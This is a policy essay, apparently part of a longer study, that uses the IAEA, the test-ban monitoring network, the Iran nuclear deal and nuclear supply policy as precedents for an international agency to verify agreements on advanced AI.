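The first row fails this test because a month is longer than ten days. Cochran thought the ten-day estimate was realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even immediate detection would leave too little time for the agency to write its report and the Board to pass it on, let alone for diplomacy to work. He added that limited resources and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

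The quantities are disputed too. The US Department of Energy sets the figure for plutonium at 4 kilograms, half the agency's, and Cochran and his colleagues wanted to cut the agency's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, which the agency would struggle to afford, so the figures depend partly on what member states will pay for.

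AI has no agreed equivalent of this table. Governments would have to decide how much compute, or what level of capability, counts as significant, and how quickly a secret project could turn it into a military advantage. Without those estimates, an AI inspectorate could not tell whether even monthly visits to data centres were frequent enough.

### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

By 2022 there had been six cases of noncompliance with safeguards, according to VCDNP (2022), a nonproliferation research centre in Vienna. Romania and Libya helped expose their own past violations, and Iran's case is closely linked to its 2015 nuclear deal. In the other three, safeguards failed at different points.

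Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Through the 1980s inspectors checked the declared fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraq was working on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites, and even in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency's routine inspections covered only declared material. In principle it could have asked for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to accept much more intrusive inspections.

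Iraq had also tried to exploit the inspection timetable. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a single bomb before inspectors noticed that the fuel was missing. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

In 1993 the agency started a reform programme. Inspectors could take environmental samples at places they already visited under existing agreements, but they needed new legal authority to go elsewhere, which led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997. States choose whether to accept a protocol, but once it is in force they are legally bound to declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use only for countries with a protocol in force. These new legal obligations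 gave inspectors access they had lacked in Iraq, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention's legal force did little to expose the Soviet programme.

The agency succeeded in detecting undeclared plutonium work in **North Korea**. The country had told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, but samples that inspectors took in 1992 indicated that it had done so several times over several years. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites suspected of holding waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained even from that vote.

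North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. When that agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the first referral. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

The inspectors found the discrepancy within months of their first visit, but no government was both willing and able to punish North Korea enough to outweigh its interest in a bomb. The United States couldn't threaten to resume racing, as a cheated state does in the repeated game, because it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. It needed either sanctions, which depended on China, or military force, which put South Korea at risk. Two rivals of similar strength can each respond to cheating by resuming their own programmes.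 North Korea's case is therefore weaker evidence against a US-Chinese AI agreement than it first appears.

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The following April the United States said it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. The agency hadn't detected it. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after clearing the ruins and putting up a new building. They still found uranium particles that didn't match Syria's declared material. Syria then refused to let them return or to visit three other suspected sites.

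The agency had the right to request a special inspection but didn't use it, perhaps because another refusal would have exposed its weakness. In 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council, with Russia and China opposed, and the Council took no action. Syria didn't promise inspectors access until 2025, under the new government that followed the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

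The voting rules explain part of this pattern. No country has a veto on the Board, so a majority can publish a finding that a great power dislikes. Al-Monitor reported that in September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China again voting against. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes this as the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. Russia and China can each veto any penalty in the Council, much as the consensus rule let Russia weaken the Geneva mandate. An AI agency without enforcement powers would do better to decide its factual findings by majority vote, although the major powers might refuse to join on those terms.

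*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* suggests that the Security Council adopt generic resolutions in advance, which would not affect states in good standing. The Council's members would settle the consequences of a breach before they knew whose ally had committed it. Each permanent member would have to give up some of its freedom to protect its allies, which is probably why the Council has not adopted the idea.

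### The five states that keep their weapons

The United States had proposed a much stronger agency in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Both countries accepted the IAEA in 1957, in large part because it did not restrict their arsenals.

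The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament. That promise is legally binding, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspectors to verify it.

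The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards voluntarily, at selected facilities. The agency concluded for 2024 that nuclear material at those facilities had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", Nuclear Engineering International reported. These states can legally remove material from inspection, while doing the same in Japan or Brazil could be a breach. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and inspectors there see only particular facilities and items.

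The agency therefore restrained the spread of nuclear weapons but not the arms race between the superpowers. The world's stockpile grew from just under 40,000 warheads in 1970, when the NPT took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986, mainly because of the Soviet build-up. By January 2025 it had fallen to 12,241, about 90% of them American and Russian, according to SIPRI figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The reductions came from the end of the Cold War and from decisions and agreements in Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026.

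An AI agency on the same pattern would inspect countries such as Brazil and Belgium but not the United States or China. It might still discourage other countries from starting dangerous programmes, and it could reassure rivals if both accepted inspection. Argentina and Brazil, which had each developed uranium enrichment outside IAEA safeguards, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities and let the IAEA check both. But their civilian governments had already begun to cooperate, so the inspections probably did more to consolidate the end of their rivalry than to cause it.

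### The 2026 review conference

The latest NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that the 191 parties could not reach consensus even on a watered-down text. The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on the reference. Iran rejected it and also objected that negotiators had removed language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

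Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, though they disagreed about a great deal, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the passages that negotiators cut or weakened between the first draft and the last, including those on a successor to New START, no first use, and the expansion of arsenals. Negotiators also dropped references to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, just as the United States had dropped such language from its Political Declaration.

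Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the conference's failure on both the Iran war and the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The UN's Izumi Nakamitsu pointed out that the failure didn't change the treaty's legal force. Inspectors also don't need a conference document to do their work. But Nakamitsu told the five states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their commitments if the five neglected their own. Conference president Do Hung Viet went further and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That looks premature while the safeguards agreements stay in force, though the next conference is not until 2031.

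### An "IAEA for AI"?

A month after OpenAI's leaders proposed something like an IAEA for superintelligence, the London think tank Chatham House published a commentary titled *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. In it, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that the comparison is misleading and that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave measurable traces, so controlling these materials controls the weapon. AI is mainly software with many uses, and open-source models make it even harder to contain.

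They also argued that nuclear safeguards were a response to a known danger, while there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic one. Governments have since come to value AI more as a strategic asset, as the National Security Agency's interest in Mythos shows. But that doesn't mean they agree that AI poses a shared danger, and a government that prizes a capability may be less willing to show it to inspectors.

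Afina and Lewis called the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the 1980s, and credited the agency with helping to reverse the violations it discovered, except North Korea's. This assessment is generous, given what happened in Syria and Libya. Israel bombed and destroyed Syria's reactor before the agency knew about it. Libya gave up its programme after secret talks with the United States and Britain, and inspectors then verified the result.

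As alternatives, they proposed product approval like that of the US Food and Drug Administration and an international agency inspired by the UN's climate science panel. The UN has since created a body similar to the second, its Scientific Panel on AI, but it has no military mandate.

In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson responded to critics who claim that AI offers nothing to inspect. They argued that digital technology is physical. Computation needs hardware, space and energy, and American export controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. This answers the critics' claim, but it leaves open the harder question of whether inspectors could tell what a computer was being used for.

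They are mainly interested, however, in how the IAEA is organized, and they attribute its effectiveness to a secretariat that is both technically skilled and politically independent. Joanna Bryson had seen the opposite arrangement as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body with 29 members. At the first Trump administration's insistence, its terms of reference excluded high-level norms and policy, as well as national defence. For at least its first three years, its steering committee interpreted this to mean that the experts could not study AI governance, broadly understood. The experts chose their own projects and produced reports, but had little contact with the governments they were supposed to advise.

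Backovsky and Bryson cite Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general in 2003, as an example of the agency's independence. He told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, which contradicted the American case for war. He was right, but the United States invaded two weeks later. His findings gave other governments a reason to oppose the war, but could not stop the United States, which had already decided to fight.

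*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with the US-Russian START treaties, the chemical weapons inspectorate (the OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention and an export-control arrangement. It concludes that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. It also notes that the IAEA's Board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest with members elected from different regions. A similar rule would guarantee the United States and China a say in an AI agency, and neither is likely to join without that guarantee.

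Each case study includes a suspected violation, so the cases are more useful for showing where agreements break down than for estimating how often they work. The five arrangements also differ too much to separate the effect of verification from the effect of legal force or great-power support.

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil 2024) argues that enforcement depends on whether powerful states want it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect any member at 12 hours' notice if another member requests it, and the accused state may not refuse, but no government has ever made such a request. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger action in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

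Wasil still values an imperfect agreement because its purpose would be to gain time for safety research, not to stop advanced AI permanently. He suggests that a joint international laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build such systems safely. In Gan's model of a frontier AI pause, however, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, which might be long enough to matter for AI, but North Korea spent part of that time secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to the bomb.

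## Monitoring without a binding treaty: the test-ban organization and the Iran nuclear deal

IAEA inspectors mostly work under binding agreements, which a nonbinding AI agency would not have. Two other arrangements are closer precedents. A test-ban organization in Vienna has monitored the world for nuclear explosions since the late 1990s under a treaty that has never taken effect. From 2016, the IAEA checked limits on uranium enrichment that Iran had accepted only as political commitments.

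### Why the test-ban treaty is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. Diplomats negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the following month by 158 votes to 3. Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hope to bypass Russia's opposition in the same way.

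The treaty itself contained a second veto, which the General Assembly vote did not remove. The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can keep it out of force for everyone else. The 44 are the states that took part in the conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

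By autumn 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests.

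Under general treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In 2016 the five recognized nuclear-weapon states said jointly that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test-ban treaty. Most countries therefore have a weak legal duty not to test, but no international body can enforce it.

### A monitoring network that runs provisionally

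In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to have the monitoring system ready when the treaty takes effect. Engineers can test such a system only by running it, so the commission has operated it provisionally ever since. The name CTBTO is used for both the commission and the organization it is supposed to become. In 2025 the commission had about 340 staff and a budget of $139 million.

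The network uses four technologies. The station counts come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Technology | What the stations record | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
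| Total | | 321 | 293 |

The planned stations and their 16 supporting laboratories are in 89 countries, only 42 of which have a formal facility agreement in force with the commission. The United States, China and Russia all host stations, although none of them is now a party to the treaty. Hosting is fairly easy for them to accept, because every signatory can use the data and the stations reveal little about their hosts. An infrasound station in Alaska, for example, reveals much more about distant explosions than about American secrets. Some countries also use the network for tsunami warnings.

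Funding is a more immediate problem than the treaty's legal status. The commission cannot keep running equipment past the end of its useful life, according to the annual report, yet the signatories allowed no nominal growth in its budget for 2026 and 2027.

### How the network finds an explosion

An underground explosion sends out waves that travel at different speeds. In the Earth's crust, compression waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres per second and shear waves at roughly 3.5. A station 300 kilometres away would record the compression wave after 50 seconds and the shear wave after about 86, so the 36-second gap tells analysts how far away the source was. Distances from three or more stations give its location. (The real calculation uses many more stations and a model of the Earth's interior.)

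The form of the signal helps analysts tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, masses of rock slide past each other and produce relatively stronger shear waves.

Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so the CTBTO also looks for radioactive gases, especially xenon, that may leak from the site. Its analysts model the winds to check whether the gas could have come from there.

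CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) records how this worked after North Korea's largest test:

1. At 03:30 UTC on 3 September, 36 seismic stations contributed to an automatic detection. Member states received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later.
2. On 5 September human analysts issued their own bulletin, based on 131 seismic stations. They identified a man-made explosion and located it to within 109 square kilometres. That was easily precise enough for an on-site inspection, which can cover up to 1,000.
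3. Over the following months, the radionuclide stations found no radioactivity from the test.

By its own standard, the CTBTO never confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. The treaty leaves that judgement to states, and few doubted that the explosion was nuclear. NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), a report from a Norwegian seismological observatory, put the yield at 120 kilotons, eight times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

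The test-ban organization's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. In 2006 the network was only 60% operational, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded the small first test, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. Two weeks later, a station 7,500 kilometres away in Canada picked up traces of xenon. After the 2013 test, xenon took about 55 days to appear. The network therefore detected the explosions within hours, but physical proof that they were nuclear took weeks at best. By comparison, the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for 14 years.

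North Korea was not trying to hide its tests, however, and announced the first one six days in advance. The detections show that the sensors work, but they are weak evidence of how well the sensors would detect a test that a country tried carefully to hide. Near-certain detection also did not deter North Korea, which had never signed the treaty and wanted other countries to know that it had the bomb.

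### The disputed explosion at Lop Nur

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US Under Secretary of State, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. He said China had set it off in a large underground chamber to muffle the seismic signal, a technique called decoupling. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, another American official later cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. He said the event was consistent with a single explosion and did not look like mining or an earthquake.

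The network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. But CTBTO (2026) said that it could identify a probable nuclear test only if it was equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far smaller. China denied the accusation. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the country's ambassador in Vienna said that the CTBTO had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test. The lack of such a detection doesn't clear China, because the network could not have identified a test that small.

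Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that DiNanno also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. If the accusation is true, some of those tests could also fall below the network's threshold.

In such disputes, the treaty would let any party request an on-site inspection, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the organization's executive council approved. No state would have a veto. But these inspections become available only when the treaty takes effect. The CTBTO trains inspectors and planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, but it has no right to send anyone to Lop Nur. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) thinks the lack of inspections and the years that have passed make the dispute hard to settle objectively.

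The CTBTO can monitor for nuclear tests without a treaty in force as long as it relies on sensors outside the suspected country's control. If the evidence is inside that country, the CTBTO needs a legal right of access, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

States could agree to visits without the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls for voluntary confidence-building measures at the test sites, an idea that campaigners proposed in 2005 and some governments dismissed as premature. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, October 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The United States is also trying to improve its sensors. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional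 explosives meant to make muffled nuclear tests easier to detect.

### The testing moratoria since 2025

The five nuclear-weapon states all stopped testing between 1990 and 1996 and declared their own moratoria. An earlier pause lasted only from 1958 to 1961. Countries had conducted more than 2,000 tests by 1996 and have conducted fewer than a dozen since, six of them in North Korea.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the halt in testing, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before negotiations began in 1994. But France and China each ran a last series of tests and stopped in the months before the treaty opened for signature, probably because the ban was approaching.

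The moratoria have come under strain since October 2025, when Donald Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. It wasn't clear at first whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of nuclear-capable missiles. That autumn, in the General Assembly's First Committee, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty.

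Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that Russia would resume nuclear testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reports that in mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organizations in Vienna, said Russia was keeping its moratorium but would respond to a test by any other state. It adds that Trump wanted to discuss nuclear weapons with Russia and China at a summit in Shenzhen. None of the three countries had announced a nuclear test explosion by mid-November.

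In the repeated game described earlier, this kind of conditional promise can sustain restraint if each side can see what the other does. Each can detect large explosions, but below about 500 tonnes, suspicion may be enough to end the restraint, since Trump assumed that Russia and China were already testing when he used the phrase "equal basis".

The United States still has a strong reason not to resume nuclear testing. It conducted more than half of all nuclear tests, while China conducted about 45, so Chinese weapon designers would probably learn more than American ones from a general return to testing.

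### Which parts of the Iran deal were binding

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the text of the deal. That November, the State Department told Congressman Mike Pompeo that the deal consisted of political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. The United States abandoned its commitments in 2018.

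Several binding instruments surrounded these commitments:

| Part of the arrangement | Where it came from | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges | The deal | No |
| Relief from American sanctions | The deal, through presidential waivers | No |
| Basic inspections of nuclear material | Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974 | Yes |
| Wider access for inspectors | The Additional Protocol, which Iran applied provisionally | Only while Iran chose to apply it |
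| Lifting and possible return of UN sanctions | Security Council Resolution 2231 | Yes, for all UN members |

The Security Council normally writes "decides" to create an obligation and "calls upon" to make an appeal. In Resolution 2231 it only called upon states to support the deal, so most lawyers thought the enrichment limits remained nonbinding. In 2010 the Council had "decided" that Iran must not work on missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, but in Resolution 2231 it called upon Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry them.

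The resolution's most unusual provision became known as snapback. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote but could not block the return of sanctions. Russia and China had therefore agreed in advance to give up their power to protect Iran, which they would have been very unlikely to do after a breach.

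### Limits, breakout time and compliance

| | Shortly before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 5% (20% until early 2014) | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges at the two enrichment sites | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | Yes | None | 15 years |

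(Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium.)

These limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal raised it from two or three months to about a year. If inspectors had discovered a breach within a month, other governments would have had around 11 months to respond. The deal gave them more time both by monitoring Iran more closely and by leaving it with fewer centrifuges.

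Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed some 13,000 centrifuges and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. From January 2016 the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran twice exceeded the limit on heavy water, a reactor material, by less than 1%, and corrected this both times. The IAEA reported the measurements, and a joint commission of the parties was responsible for settling disputes about compliance.

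These were deep changes for a nonbinding deal. The United States would have made its cuts under the Moscow Treaty anyway, but Iran would almost certainly not have made these changes without the deal. Downs and his co-authors would expect such cooperation to need enforcement, and this deal had it. Iran stood to lose its sanctions relief if it broke its promises, whether or not they were legally binding.

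### How the deal ended

Iran's verified compliance did not keep the United States in the deal. In May 2018 Trump withdrew and began to restore American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within its limits. He wanted different terms, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

Iran kept to the main limits for another year, while the European parties tried to preserve some of its trade. Then it broke them in steps:

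- **July 2019:** it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level.
- **November 2019:** it resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- **January 2021:** it began enriching to 20%.
- **February 2021:** it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.
- **April 2021:** it began enriching to 60%.

Iran presented its early steps as reversible responses to the American withdrawal, much as a cheated state might act in a repeated game where punishment is temporary. The pressure did not bring the United States back, and talks with the Biden administration stalled in 2022. By 2024, American officials put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

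On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. When the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to IAEA figures in Radio Farda's *آژانس*. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity". Soon after the attacks, Iran's president put into effect a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

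That August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, and UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China could not veto this in the Security Council because the procedure was automatic. But they called it legally void and refused to recognize the sanctions, and the procedure could not make them apply the penalties.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By mid-November inspectors had been shut out of the main nuclear sites for more than 16 months. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruling out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors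 visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but the IAEA said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material.

Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of verification, not evidence of diversion. The agency also still doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. The agency cannot say where the enriched uranium is, though Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that it had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities.

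### Would a treaty have lasted?

The best argument for a treaty is that it might have delayed the American withdrawal. Congress had left many sanctions in law, and the president suspended them with waivers that he had to keep renewing. Trump could end the relief by refusing to renew the waivers. If the Senate had ratified a treaty and Congress had repealed those sanctions, he would have had to give formal notice and find another legal basis for some of the penalties. A deal with enough support to pass the Senate might also have appealed more to his party.

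But Barack Obama could not have got the Senate to approve such a treaty. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, while a treaty would have needed two-thirds support. Ratification might not have kept Trump from leaving the deal. His first administration left two treaties that the Senate had approved, the ban on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020.

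The United States and Iran also had a binding agreement, a 1955 friendship treaty. Iran used it to challenge the restored sanctions at the International Court of Justice. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to lift obstacles to trade in food, medicine and aircraft safety parts. The United States announced the same day that it would terminate the treaty.

The claim that no legal form survives a change of interest fits this record better, though "interest" may be the wrong word. America's security position had changed little between 2015 and 2018, and its European allies still wanted the deal, but it had a new president. Legal commitments are supposed to outlast changes of government, but in these cases they didn't. Iran's safeguards agreement was also binding, and it did not keep inspectors at the enrichment sites after the bombing, though it did give the Board grounds for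 referring Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

The testing moratoria have lasted for three decades with less legal support than Iran's safeguards agreement had. One likely reason is that the nuclear powers all refrain from testing, and each can respond to a test with one of its own. Under the Iran deal, Iran gave up material and machines that would take time to replace, while the United States lifted sanctions that it could restore within months. An AI agreement in which the United States and China accepted the same limits would resemble the moratoria more than the Iran deal. But experienced nuclear powers can maintain their arsenals without explosive tests, while the US and Chinese governments both see advanced AI as the source of future military power.

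### What Iran suggests about an AI agency

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, supports an IAEA for AI but thinks Iran shows that it would not be enough. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argues that the IAEA had both access and credibility, and that hardly anyone disputed its main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Agreement on the facts doesn't tell governments what to do when a state decides it would be safer breaking the rules. (He adds that the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in place.)

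Brundage could have put this more strongly, because accurate findings can also increase the danger. The IAEA's figures on Iran's uranium enriched to 60% gave the country's enemies an argument for attacking. A reliable report that a rival was close to a decisive AI system could have the same effect.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment much more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. With AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could eventually help, but says nobody knows how well they would work.

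Breakout times might also be much shorter for AI. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could plausibly take only hours, minutes or even seconds, but says that others may take months and that nobody knows yet. If a change took only hours, even continuous inspection would leave governments almost no time to act. Iran's year of breakout time came largely from giving up centrifuges and enriched uranium, which inspectors then made sure it did not replace. An AI agreement aiming for a similar margin would probably have to limit each side's use of compute as well as monitor it.

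## Giving and withholding technology

Governments can limit another country's compute by refusing to sell it chips, or they can offer it chips in return for restraint. Neither step needs a Security Council vote. An agency without enforcement powers could still influence states if suppliers made access to technology depend on following its rules. Suppliers of nuclear technology have tried both offers and refusals since the 1950s.

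### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in a UN speech that became known as "Atoms for Peace". Nuclear powers would give the agency weapons-grade uranium and other materials, which it would share with other countries for uses such as agriculture, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The IAEA never became the shared stockpile he proposed, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. But it did help its members use nuclear technology as well as inspect them, and for its first decade it was mainly a scientific and technical organization. Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for Peace* that this double role was pivotal in getting states to accept the agency, even though it looks contradictory.

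Civilian help also made the NPT easier to accept. The superpowers' early drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that would have to give up the option of building a bomb objected, and from the second half of 1967 Washington and Moscow added promises of civilian cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* therefore treats the NPT as a trade of technology for restraint. The scholar Dane Swango disputes this, because in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping states that joined and was willing to help some that stayed out. But Swango also reports that non-aligned countries, and even the superpowers' allies, refused to join a discriminatory treaty unless they got something in return.

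After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, most major nuclear suppliers tightened their conditions and began to require customers to join nonproliferation agreements. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2020) uses case studies to show that this requirement persuaded states to join the NPT.

### Did civilian help make bombs easier to build?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined the IAEA's own assistance since 1972 and found that countries it helped with the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps that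 turn uranium into fuel and deal with it after use) were also more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Selection is a problem here, as in studies of treaties. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so assistance may partly reflect that desire rather than cause it. Hymans (2011) even argues that civilian cooperation may often make developing countries less able to build weapons.

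Nuclear energy programmes have led to weapons programmes much less often than Fuhrmann's result might suggest. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Seven had no nuclear energy programme at the time. Only five had started building a power reactor before seeking weapons, and only Argentina had one running. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never sought weapons.

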